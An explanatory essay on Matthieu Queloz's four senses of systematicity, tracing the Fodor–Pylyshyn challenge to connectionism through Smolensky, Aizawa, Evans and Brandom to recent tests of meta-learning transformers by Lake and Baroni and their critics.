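# Matthieu Queloz on the senses of systematicity and what they ask of neural networks

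## What did Fodor and Pylyshyn mean by the systematicity of thought?

In cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, "the systematicity of thought" usually refers to a pattern in what people can think. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025), the Bern philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that the phrase has four senses, and that long attention to this one has obscured an older and broader demand that a body of thought form a coherent whole. The narrow sense dates from 1988, when it arose in a dispute about whether neural networks can explain the mind.

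Classicism is the view that cognition is rule-governed manipulation of discrete symbols, roughly what a conventional computer does with strings of characters. Connectionism is the view that neural networks are the best models of cognition. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Each unit sums the activity that reaches it and passes some on. Training changes the weights, which hold what the network has learned, rather than adding to a stored list of symbols. Connectionism was gaining support quickly in the mid-1980s. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that it was the wrong theory of thinking. They did not dispute that the brain is a network of neurons, but they claimed that the mind works on symbols at the level where inner states represent things such as John, Mary or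 love.

### A pattern in what people can think

Fodor and Pylyshyn began with language. A native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might lack this ability. Each entry would be a separate thing to learn, so they could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary, unlike sentences, does have to be learned this way, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer".

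They argued that thought has the same pattern, because to understand a sentence is to entertain the thought it expresses. They thought the pattern extended to creatures without language too. It would be very odd, they thought, if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They were willing to bet that such gaps are rare, though they had no experiments to support this. Kenneth Aizawa, in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (2020), reports that some critics have called systematicity a myth partly because Fodor never documented it from the scientific literature.

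The claim is about abilities rather than beliefs. As Queloz points out, plenty of people think that humans walk dogs without thinking that dogs walk humans, but they could think it. Fodor allowed that a mind able to grasp only one of these thoughts is conceivable, but no such minds seem to exist. Aizawa describes the two abilities as mutually dependent, so that a thinker who lacked either would also lack the other.

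Reasoning is systematic too. Anyone who can infer p from "p and q" can also infer m from "m and n", which is called inferential systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn described minds that lack this systematicity, which nobody has ever encountered. One can simplify premises with one, three or five conjuncts but not with two, four or six, and another simplifies only premises it acquired on a Tuesday.

Systematicity gives Fodor and Pylyshyn a weaker premise than productivity, the capacity to produce and understand new thoughts without limit. "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" can always take another clause, and a finite brain presumably manages this by building long thoughts out of short ones. But a connectionist can deny that this capacity is unlimited, since nobody ever utters more than a finite number of sentences. The argument from systematicity reaches the same conclusion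 using only a few short thoughts that people plainly have.

Compositionality is harder to leave out. A language or system of thought is compositional when the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. "Brown cow" is compositional because anything it applies to is brown and is a cow. "Kicked the bucket", in the sense of dying, is not compositional, and knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding it. Fodor and Pylyshyn needed compositionality because the abilities that come together are also related in meaning. The ability to think that John loves the girl brings with it the ability to think that the girl loves John, but not the ability to think that two and two make four. That makes sense if the two thoughts about John are made of the same parts with the same meanings.

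The pattern may not be this general. In *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004), Kent Johnson took a standard definition, on which you can swap any word for another of the same grammatical kind and still have a sentence, and found many counterexamples in English. You can say "put your gear down" and "stow your gear", but not "stow your gear down" or "put your gear". Similarly, "the basket is full" is a sentence, but "John is fond" is not. These cases refute the universal claim about language, and Johnson thought the claim about thought was no more defensible. They weaken the 1988 argument less, because it needs only some thoughts to come in clusters. Fodor held, in a remark that Aizawa quotes, that "just a little systematicity of thought" would be enough, because the rival theories were compatible with there being none.

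### Grammars and lists

On the classicist account, the inner state that represents aRb, the thought that a stands in relation R to b, literally contains a symbol for a, a symbol for R and a symbol for b. Fodor called this inner system of symbols, with its own syntax and semantics, the language of thought. A mind that can build aRb in this way has the symbols and a rule for putting a name on either side of a relation, which is all it needs to build bRa. Inference works similarly. A single operation turns anything of the form P&Q into P, so it applies to "m and n" as readily as to "p and q".

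In the simple network that Fodor and Pylyshyn used for contrast, one node stands for A&B and another for A, and exciting the first excites the second, which is a kind of inference. But the node labeled "A&B" has no part that means A. The label is there for the human reader, and the network would run the same way without it. The network also passes from C&D to C only if its designer or its training has added that connection too. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that spreading each node's content over many units would make no difference, because parts of a pattern of activity need not have meanings of their own.

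Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas, in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), illustrate the point with a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store this language is probably a lookup table with four entries, each an unanalysed whole. The table covers every sentence, but it gives no reason why every speaker should have these four. Without bRa, it would still be a working table with three entries, and a table could store any of the fifteen non-empty subsets of the four sentences just as well. A grammar with one relation and a free choice of names allows only three sets: aRa if the only name is a, bRb if the only name is b, and all four sentences if it has both names. If every speaker has exactly these four sentences, the grammar accounts for a fact that the table leaves as a coincidence.

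The same difference appears when a mind loses a thought. Aizawa imagines a mind with four unstructured symbols, ◆, ♥, ♣ and ♠, where ♥ means that John loves Mary and ♣ means that Mary loves John. If this mind loses ♥, it need not lose ♣. If it had a language of thought, it could lose the thought that John loves Mary by losing its concept of John, of Mary or of loving, or the rule that combines them. Any of these losses would also make it lose the thought that Mary loves John.

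Goodale and Mascarenhas say that a real brain might still store such a small language as a list, but they claim that only a description containing a, b and R can show why the list is complete.

### The dilemma

A connectionist can respond by designing a network that has the pattern. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published as an article in 1990) that this response leads to a dilemma. If connectionism cannot account for systematicity, it is not an adequate basis for a theory of cognition. If it can do so only through processes that respond to the parts of mental representations, then the network is at best an implementation of a language of thought, much as a circuit implements the program it runs.

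Nobody disputed that such an implementation is possible. Connectionists had pointed out that, leaving aside limits on memory, one can build any computing machine out of network units. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionist research should be understood as the study of such implementations.

In their 1990 article, Fodor and McLaughlin also made the demand stricter. As Queloz explains, they wanted systematicity to follow as a matter of nomic necessity, that is, from the laws of the theory. One network that represents both aRb and bRa does not meet this demand. In a passage that Aizawa quotes, they granted that a designer could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa. The designer could equally wire it to represent aRb if and only if it represents an unrelated thought, zSq. Connectionism permits both networks, so it does not explain why minds of the second kind never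 occur.

### Smolensky's vectors

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist then at the University of Colorado, accepted that systematicity needs explaining and looked for a way for networks to explain it without merely implementing a classical symbol system. He proposed representing who does what by multiplication, an idea that *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) develops at length. Each filler (John, Mary) and each role (the lover, the loved) is a vector, or list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The resulting grid is the tensor product of the two vectors. The network then adds the bindings together.

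Take some arbitrary values. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1). Two numbers times two numbers gives four products, so four units are enough. Leaving the verb aside, "John loves Mary" comes out like this:

| Unit | John × lover | Mary × loved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filler number × first role number | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| First filler number × second role number | 1 | −3 | −2 |
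| Second filler number × first role number | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second filler number × second role number | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The state of the network is (4, −2, 3, 1). The same recipe gives (4, 2, 3, −1) for "Mary loves John", so the two thoughts are different states with the same ingredients. We can also recover the ingredients. Multiplying each half of the state by the lover role and adding gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2 and 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Halving the result, to correct for the length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), which is John. The same steps with the loved role give (3, 1), which is Mary. The answers are exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. The state has something very like constituent structure, even though no single unit stands for John and every number in the state mixes a contribution from John with one from Mary.

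Classicists were not persuaded. A classical expression contains its parts, and the parts help to cause what happens next. The state (4, −2, 3, 1) does not contain John's vector. One can calculate the vector from that state, but it is not obvious how something that exists only as the result of a possible calculation could cause anything. If the roles and fillers do explain systematicity, classicists can claim that the explanation is a classical one. Fodor, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), described Smolensky's vectors as encodings of classical trees, the branching structures that show how a sentence divides into phrases.

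The demand for a law is even harder to meet. Smolensky's scheme lets every filler combine with every role, but he chose to design it that way. A network in which John could combine only with the lover role would be just as connectionist. So tensor products answer the charge that a network's states cannot have structure, but they don't explain why all minds should have this structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that although Smolensky rejected the classicists' conclusion, he agreed that symbols provide systematicity almost automatically, while getting it from a network takes considerable ingenuity.

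### Does classicism guarantee systematicity?

In *Explaining Systematicity* (1997), Aizawa argued that the classicists had set a standard so high that their own theory failed it. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his central case. A machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not "Mary loves John" or the other two reversals. The machine is compositional, because the meaning of each sentence is fixed by its meaningful parts and their order, but it is not systematic, even though it uses symbols. Making the grammar recursive, so that it can embed sentences in other sentences, does not help. The machine could then negate any sentence it can write, and negate the result, but still be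 unable to write "Mary loves John".

The classicist will want to add that the rules let any name fill either slot. Aizawa compared adding such assumptions to Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Because Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre, he had to stipulate that the circles carrying the two planets stay in line with the Sun. For Copernicus, the planets' closeness to the Sun in the sky followed from their layout. By this standard, connectionism with a helpful wiring assumption and classicism with a helpful grammar both rely on stipulation, as Ptolemy did.

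Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbolic systems are systematic by default. A grammar can block bRa by sorting the names into two classes and allowing only one class in the first slot. But that grammar is more complicated than one without the restriction, and the restriction needs explaining. With a network, by contrast, the extra work goes into producing the pattern. Aizawa traces this appeal to simplicity to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued in the 1950s that if English had a longest sentence, a list of sentences could in principle cover the language, but would be too complex to be useful or interesting.

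This is a good reply, but it weakens the classicist's position. A classicist who settles for "by default" instead of "by law" can no longer fault Smolensky merely because his theory permits unsystematic networks. The classicist can still argue, by inference to the best explanation, for the theory that needs fewer special assumptions. That advantage is real but a matter of degree, and a connectionist could erode it by finding a kind of network in which recombination comes easily. Some theorists want to restore the necessity. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention an attempt by Phillips and Wilson to use category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with structure, to pick out the symbolic theories that must be systematic.

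On either reading, the argument is about why a pattern exists, and test scores bear on it only partly. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically. If a network can implement a symbolic system, it can do whatever that system does. A network that handles aRb but fails on bRa is a poor model of human thinking. If a network never fails, we still have to explain why it has the whole pattern. Aizawa named another 1997 paper after this contrast, *Exhibiting versus Explaining Systematicity*. Queloz notes that researchers have since turned systematicity into benchmarks for neural networks. But a lookup table for the four-sentence language would get full marks on a test of those four sentences.

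## Which senses of systematicity does Queloz distinguish?

It helps to have separate names for a pattern and the structure that explains it, because a lookup table can reproduce the pattern without having any such structure. Queloz starts from an ambiguity in the word "thought", which can mean the activity of thinking or what someone thinks. "The systematicity of thought" can therefore describe thinkers or the contents of their thoughts.

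Queloz's first sense, the systematicity of thinking, is a pattern in thinkers' capacities in which having one capacity goes with having certain others. Fodor and Pylyshyn's observation about John and Mary belongs here, because it concerns who can think what. Inferential systematicity belongs here too, because it is a fact about reasoners that anyone who can infer p from "p and q" can also infer m from "m and n", and a psychologist could in principle find an exception. The fact that "p and q" entails p, by contrast, is about contents and would hold even if nobody could reason.

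Microsystematicity is the internal structure of a single thought, which is made of recombinable parts. The philosopher Gareth Evans, whose *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) Queloz relies on, pictured the thought that John is happy as the point where two series of thoughts cross. In one series, John stays the same and the property varies (John is happy, John is sad), while in the other, happiness stays the same and the person varies. In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, a 2024 preprint, Queloz quotes a related point that Wittgenstein had made earlier in conversation. If John were the only person one could ever call happy, there would be no need to mention him, and the word "happy" would be enough on its own.

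This structure does not depend on what anyone can think. "Mary loves John" has the same parts as "John loves Mary" even if some unusual thinker can grasp only one of them. For Queloz, microsystematicity is also all or nothing, since a thought either has recombinable parts or lacks them.

### Many thoughts together

Macrosystematicity is the degree to which many propositions fit together into an ordered whole. Queloz gives it five dimensions: consistency, coherence, comprehensiveness, principledness and parsimony. Paul Hoyningen-Huene lists nine dimensions and Nicholas Rescher lists eleven, but Queloz thinks that many of the extra ones either matter only in particular fields or fall under his five.

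Here is an invented example. Over a week, a library's chatbot gives users these answers:

1. Every member may borrow ten books at a time.
2. Members under twelve may borrow only five books at a time.
3. Late books incur a fine because the library has a red door.
4. Anna may renew her novel.
5. Ben may not renew his atlas.

Each statement is well formed, and the chatbot can recombine the parts to produce "Ben may renew his novel" just as easily. Taken together, though, the answers don't form a coherent body of thought.

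Consistency is the absence of contradictions. Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other if the library has any members under twelve. Coherence also requires the propositions to support one another. Statement 3 contradicts nothing, but a red door is no reason for a fine, and nothing else on the list gives one. Comprehensiveness means having no gaps. If the library also lends films, the chatbot has left them out.

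Principledness means bringing particular cases under general principles or laws. The rulings about Anna and Ben might both be right, but no rule connects them. Suppose a user asks for the rules, and the chatbot replies that members called Anna may renew novels and members called Ben may not renew atlases. Each ruling now falls under a principle, but there are as many principles as rulings, so the chatbot's answer lacks parsimony, which is economy in the number of principles.

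Most of these failings come in degrees, since the chatbot could cover more of what the library lends or need fewer rules. Consistency is harder to grade because, strictly speaking, a set of statements either contains a contradiction or does not. Queloz writes of the extent to which a set avoids contradictions, which presumably means how many there are or how much else depends on them.

The dimensions can also conflict. If the library extends its rules to films, maps and musical instruments, the rules become more comprehensive, but each kind of item may need its own loan period, which would make them less parsimonious. If it adopts the principle that members may renew anything nobody else has reserved, the rules become more principled, but the principle contradicts statement 5 if nobody has reserved Ben's atlas. Queloz compares the problem to designing a car, where the engineer has to balance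 speed against safety. He gives no rule for weighing one dimension against another, so there may be no answer to which of two sets with different flaws is more systematic.

### An ideal that guides thinking

Queloz's fourth sense, the regulative ideal of systematicity, is that thinkers should strive to make their thought more systematic. One can measure how systematic a set of statements is without holding that anyone should improve it. Like Fodor's sense, the fourth concerns thinking rather than its contents, but Fodor described how people think, whereas Queloz is concerned here with how they ought to think.

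The term "regulative ideal" comes from Kant and means a standard that guides thinking although nobody ever fully reaches it. Kant called systematic unity a *focus imaginarius*, an imaginary point, and Queloz compares it to the vanishing point in a perspective drawing. Railway tracks never meet, but to draw them properly an artist has to aim the lines at a point where they would. Queloz also mentions natural science, where researchers look for unified theories on the assumption that nature is a unified system, although they have no theory of everything.

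Someone who could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John would be a counterexample to Fodor's claim, but someone with contradictory beliefs is not a counterexample to the regulative ideal, because the ideal is a standard and not a prediction. Psychologists have documented many inconsistencies in human thinking, and Queloz responds that the ideal would have no point if people always lived up to it. This is fair, but it means that he has to defend the ideal by giving reasons for systematising rather than by pointing to how people think.

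People also have to put their thoughts into words before anyone can judge how well they fit together. Someone may always treat friends differently from strangers without having stated a principle about it, and nobody can check that principle against their others until they state it. In the 2025 article, Queloz therefore treats explicitness as a demand that comes before the five dimensions. He had counted it as a sixth dimension in the preprint.

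The preprint also had only three senses: structure in the contents of thought, patterns in people's thinking, and the ideal that thought should be systematic. Its dimensions belonged directly to the ideal. The article makes macrosystematicity a separate sense, which distinguishes the measure of systematicity from the aspiration to it. This is an improvement, because either can exist without the other. A legal code can score well on all five dimensions although it doesn't aspire to anything, and a philosopher can try for years to be systematic and still score badly.

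### Conceptual abilities in place of mental symbols

In these terms, Fodor starts from the systematicity of thinking and explains it by the structure of what people think. He then takes this structure to be that of a language of thought. Queloz accepts that thoughts have recombinable parts, but he denies that this implies a private system of symbols. He argues that the thoughts we attribute to one another on the basis of speech and action are different from unobservable symbols that cause this behaviour.

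Evans had made the same distinction. Right after asserting that thoughts have structure, he denied that thinking them has to involve using symbols. On his account, someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy exercises the same ability both times, which we call having the concept of happiness. A thought has parts in the sense that thinking it uses several such abilities.

Queloz concludes that the explanation could run in the opposite direction from Fodor's. Thoughts may have a structure because of how people acquire and use conceptual abilities, which they owe largely to their upbringing in a culture. Language may even be useful partly because it gives our thinking a structure it would otherwise lack.

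Evans's generality constraint is a condition on crediting people with thoughts. If we credit someone with the thought that a is F, they must have the conceptual resources to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. The preprint illustrates the idea behind the constraint with a robot, adapted from the philosopher Andy Clark, that can do nothing except say "The cat is on the mat" when there is a cat on a mat. Queloz thinks we would say that the robot cannot think, rather than credit it with a single thought.

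If that is right, no thinker has just half of the pattern, but only because we wouldn't call such a creature a thinker. Similarly, every triathlete can swim, cycle and run by definition, but the definition doesn't explain how anyone comes to be able to do all three, and many people can swim but not cycle. Fodor can still ask why we never meet creatures, whatever we call them, that have a state very like the thought that John loves Mary but nothing corresponding to "Mary loves John".

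Relations raise a further difficulty. To get from "John loves Mary" to "Mary loves John", a thinker needs a conception of the property of loving John, but Evans's constraint, as Queloz quotes it, covers only properties the thinker already has a conception of. The two thoughts also draw on the same three abilities, so a list of the abilities does not distinguish them. The account must explain how the abilities combine to make John the lover in one thought and the loved in the other. A classicist will suspect that whatever combines them in this way is a syntax.

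Queloz suggests looking for an explanation in how people acquire conceptual abilities and how exercising one affects the others. This is a reasonable suggestion for research, but it isn't yet an explanation. Culture also cannot fully explain the pattern if animals without language show it too, as Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet. The objection Queloz makes to Fodor in a note to the preprint also applies to Evans: structure in thought would not be enough to explain the patterns in thinking, and one would also need facts about cognitive architecture, learning history and environment.

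Evans offers a way for thoughts to have structure without mental symbols, which shows that the language of thought does not follow from the structure alone. But Fodor argued that the language of thought best explains the pattern, and on the evidence here, Evans redescribes the pattern more than he explains it.

### Meaning without atoms

Fodor also concluded that concepts are atoms; each concept gets its meaning from its relation to things in the world, independently of other concepts. A thought then gets its meaning from its concepts and how they are combined. Queloz thinks connectionists, by contrast, are committed to holism because a network's units depend on one another. Holism is the view that what a thought means depends partly on its relations to other thoughts. If systematicity required atomic concepts, connectionists could not explain it.

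Queloz takes his reply from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who distinguished recursive construction from compositional meaning. Construction is recursive when the same rules can build ever more complex thoughts out of simpler ones. Brandom argued that thoughts can be built this way even if one cannot work out the meaning of a complex thought from the meanings of its parts alone. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he presented a formal system, incompatibility semantics, that he said proved this.

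The system represents the meaning of a sentence by what the sentence is incompatible with. "Pedro is a donkey" entails "Pedro is a mammal" because everything incompatible with Pedro's being a mammal is also incompatible with his being a donkey. The treatment of "and" illustrates what Brandom had in mind. A ripe berry can be a blackberry, and it can be red, but it cannot be a red blackberry, because blackberries are red only before they ripen. "This is ripe" is therefore incompatible with "this is red and a blackberry" but not with either half alone. Turbanti (2011), in *Explicit Normativity*, refers to a blackberry example to show that the system is holistic. To find out what the conjunction excludes, one has to consider the two simpler sentences together, because separate lists of what each excludes are not enough. But one never has to consider anything more complex than those two sentences,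 so the procedure is still recursive.

Negation causes more trouble. Brandom's rule is that a claim is incompatible with "not F" exactly when the claim entails F. The logician Christian Fermüller objected in *Some Critical Remarks on Incompatibility Semantics* that entailment depends on everything in the language, including the negated sentences whose meaning the rule is meant to settle.

Fermüller and Hafner (2022), in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, consider a language with just two sentences, "It is raining in Vienna" and "It is raining in New York", which are compatible. They then add "It is not raining in Vienna". By Brandom's rule, rain in New York is incompatible with the new sentence exactly when it entails rain in Vienna. It entails rain in Vienna if it is incompatible with everything that rain in Vienna is incompatible with. But the only sentence incompatible with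 rain in Vienna is the new one, so the rule reduces to the claim that rain in New York is incompatible with the new sentence exactly when it is incompatible with the new sentence, which is true whichever way we decide.

Brandom's system avoids this by also requiring inferential conservativity, which means new vocabulary must not change the entailments among the old sentences. In the original two-sentence language, nothing was incompatible with anything, so each sentence trivially entailed the other. To preserve those entailments, we have to make "It is not raining in Vienna" incompatible with "It is raining in New York", which is absurd.

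Fermüller also gave a more general argument based on counting. For a language with two simple sentences, there are five ways to decide which sets of sentences are incoherent. Adding the negations of both sentences more than doubles the number of possibilities. The decisions about the simple sentences therefore cannot determine everything about the negated ones.

Queloz refers readers to a 2017 book by Giacomo Turbanti for a defence of Brandom. Pietro Salis, in his *Review of Turbanti, Robert Brandom's Normative Inferentialism*, reports that the book relies on conservativity to secure recursion without compositionality. Turbanti had taken the same approach in his thesis, building on a proof by Brandom's research assistant, Alp Aker, that any interpretation of a simpler language has exactly one smallest conservative extension to a richer one. Turbanti thinks conservativity also answers a long-standing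 worry about holism, because it ensures that adding complex sentences does not change what the existing ones mean.

Turbanti's book also emphasises Brandom's expressivism, the view that logical words let people state connections between claims that they already respect in practice. In the preprint, Queloz agrees with Turbanti that Brandom's position makes sense only when combined with expressivism. This view gives a reason to require conservativity, because if "not" merely lets speakers state which claims exclude which, introducing the word should not create or destroy any entailments among the claims they could already make.

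A defender could also reply that the rain example uses an unrealistically poor language. Suppose the original language had included "The sky over Vienna is cloudless", which is incompatible with rain in Vienna but not with rain in New York. Then rain in New York would not have entailed rain in Vienna, and conservativity would not have forced the absurd result. I think this reply works for the example, but a defender who makes it concedes something.

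Negation behaves properly only if the simpler language already contains enough sentences that exclude one another. Fermüller and Hafner want a semantics that also works when only their three sentences are under consideration, and Brandom's does not. His claim about recursion therefore depends on a condition he did not mention when he announced the proof.

Even without this problem, the system would account for only part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn described. It deals with "and", "not" and "necessarily", but treats "John loves Mary" as a single unanalysed sentence, so it is relevant to inferential systematicity but not to why people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Brandom has a separate account of the parts of sentences, based on which inferences remain good when one expression replaces another. In *Do inferential roles compose?* (2004), McCullagh uses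 that account to argue that a theory of meaning based on inference can be compositional. If so, holists may not need to give up compositionality.

Queloz concludes from Brandom only that systematicity is not a decisive argument against holism, and so not an insurmountable theoretical obstacle to connectionism. The difficulties with negation do not overturn this conclusion, because Fodor would need to show that no holistic theory could work, and the failure of one theory would not show that.

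## Have neural networks met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge?

Queloz answers Fodor with philosophical arguments, and he also thinks neural networks have largely caught up in practice, so that the old challenge has "lost much of its challengingness". Apart from a brief reference to Smolensky's more recent work, he gives two grounds for this. The first is Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's experiment in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). The second is the progress of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Lake and Baroni trained a small network specifically to recombine words, whereas language models pick up whatever ability they have from general text, so results for one are a poor guide to the other.

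### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni accepted that standard networks were bad at recombining words, but suspected that they lacked practice. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on 100,000 small invented languages. Each language has four content words, which stand for coloured discs, and three function words, which repeat or rearrange the discs of the words around them. The network receives some example instructions with their outputs, and must produce the right row of discs for a new instruction. Because the same word means something else in the next language, memorising what "dax" means doesn't help, and the network has to learn to work out meanings from a few examples.

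The network was a transformer, the design that language models use, with about 1.4 million weights and no added symbolic machinery. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested it on a language they had held back. Here are nine of the fourteen examples from one version of that language:

| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
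| dax wif | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| blicket wif | pink, pink, pink |
| blicket zup fep | pink, red, pink |
| blicket kiki fep | red, pink |
| blicket wif kiki fep | red, pink, pink, pink |

"Gazzer" appears only on its own. Answering "gazzer wif" requires working out that "wif" triples the disc before it and applying this to a word that has never occurred with it. The answer is three green discs. "Gazzer wif kiki blicket" also requires working out that "kiki" moves the discs for whatever follows it to the front, so the answer is pink, green, green, green. This is rather like hearing a new name once and being able to use it on either side of "loves".

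Twenty-five people gave exactly the right output 80.7% of the time. The best trained network got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9% over ten training runs. When they drew answers at random according to the best network's probabilities, it scored 82.4%, close to the human figure. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The scores are close partly by design, because the researchers mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them.

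Practice clearly helped on SCAN, a standard test in which a network turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one part of the test, the network first sees "jump" only on its own and must then interpret longer commands containing it. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of these wrong, and one with meta-learning got 0.22% wrong. But the meta-learning network failed every time when SCAN required longer action sequences than it had trained on, and it also failed on three kinds of new sentence structure in a similar test called COGS. Lake and Baroni count these as failures of productivity more than of systematicity. They also say that their method "does not solve every challenge" raised in the 1988 paper, and that it works only when a new language resembles the ones used for practice.

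### Where the trained network fails

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of Lake and Baroni's published network that generalised best, which the pair had trained only on correct answers. They kept the test language and its examples, generated 100 new instructions at random, and ran each one with every possible assignment of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 of the instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

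One of the failures was an instruction of the form "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". "Gazzer wif" gives three greens, "dax zup gazzer" gives yellow, green, yellow, and "kiki" puts the three greens first. The network gave the right answer for 1,993 of the 4,320 assignments, or 46%. Another 1,045 answers fit a different grouping of the words, in which "zup" applies to everything after it. This isn't the intended reading, but a lenient marker might accept it. The other 1,282 fit no grouping. The choice of colour shouldn't matter, but accuracy was 62% when the word seen only on its own meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

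Lake suggested privately to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the examples might have caused the errors. Shuffling the examples raised the number of correct answers to 2,785, or 64%, but accuracy for yellow was still only 41%. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard the sensitivity to order as a further failure of systematicity. Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply.

The original test included a very similar instruction, "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which the network handled well. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little unfair, because the intended and unintended groupings of the original instruction both give six green discs. The network may have grouped the words wrongly in both cases, with only the new instruction revealing the mistake. That would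 make its behaviour less erratic, but the original instruction would then be a poor test of whether it had understood the rules.

The network also did poorly on rules slightly outside its training, in which function words always produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "wif" so that it repeated a disc some other number of times. The network could learn rules for two to eight repetitions, though less reliably as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which only means leaving the disc as it is. With rules outside the range, it could not even copy an answer already in its examples.

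Lake and Baroni had reported over 99% accuracy on 26 rules that were absent from the training. But each of those rules had the maximum length of eight, and the test applied them only to single content words. The network could apparently handle a complicated new rule of a familiar length but not a trivial one of an unfamiliar length. Its failure at nine repetitions is not very surprising, since Lake and Baroni had warned that it would not automatically handle concepts outside its training. Goodale and Mascarenhas also found a failure that is harder to excuse. A new network that they trained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although its training included shorter and longer rules.

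Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found further problems. Lake and Baroni had checked their training on 200 new languages, but 179 of these used the same combination of function-word rules as some training language, regardless of which word stood for which rule. Good scores on them could therefore come partly from memory. On the worst of the 200, the network answered only 41% of the queries correctly and treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice". Lake and Baroni's networks averaged about 95% across all 200. The worst language was difficult because the only example containing the "twice" word also contained the "thrice" word, but other examples were enough to tell the two apart.

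Goodale and Mascarenhas's results refute the claim that this network is perfectly systematic. They don't directly refute the weaker claim that it is as systematic as people are, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new instructions to people. People might also get some of them wrong, since they were well short of perfect on the original test. Still, it would be astonishing if someone who could learn to triple a disc and to repeat it five times could not learn to repeat it four times. The network was also small and trained for one task, and Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test current language models.

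### Behaviour and representation

A network that made none of these mistakes might still not settle the 1988 question. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish systematic behaviour (what a system gets right) from systematic representations (internal states built from reusable parts). Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most tests since have measured behaviour.

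Psychologists have run into the same problem with animals. Some animals seemed to understand the difference between "same" and "different", but further experiments showed that they were responding to how varied the items were. If a network can pass a test by a similar shortcut, neither success nor failure reveals much about its representations. Vegner and colleagues think SCAN has this problem, because other researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on it.

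Suppose instead that a test does require systematicity. If a network passes, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that it has structured representations, and researchers can check by examining its internal states. Vegner and colleagues think finding no such structure in a network that passes would overcome the 1988 challenge. If a network fails, it may lack the structure, or it may have the structure but lose its benefit at a later stage of processing. Similarly, a child may know that a hidden toy still exists but not bother to look for it. The errors that Goodale and Mascarenhas found could have either cause.

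Deciding what a test requires is also hard. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley devised in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences as long as each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position. It is strongly systematic if it can also use words in positions where it has never encountered them. "Gazzer wif" looks like a test of strong systematicity if we count only the fourteen examples. But the invented languages all draw on the same eight words, so "gazzer" had occurred beside function words many times during the network's training, with other meanings, whereas people in the experiment had no such preparation.

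Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, measured how much a score depends on the design of the test. They trained seven small transformers to find a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that turns one six-by-six grid of digits into another. The largest solved 79.6% of ordinary new puzzles. It solved 55.3% of puzzles designed so that moves could cancel or hide one another's effects, and 15.8% of the hardest of these. Scores returned to about the ordinary level when the researchers limited the interactions between moves or gave the network all but the last move. Planning a series of moves is a different skill from grasping that Mary loves John, and many people would find these puzzles hard. But the result suggests that high scores on existing tests may depend on the parts interfering little with one another.

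Goodale and Mascarenhas object more fundamentally that Lake and Baroni never explain why their training should guarantee systematicity. On SCAN, for example, only the transformers with meta-learning reliably recombine "jump", though those without it are neural networks too. Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that connectionism permits both systematic and unsystematic minds therefore still applies.

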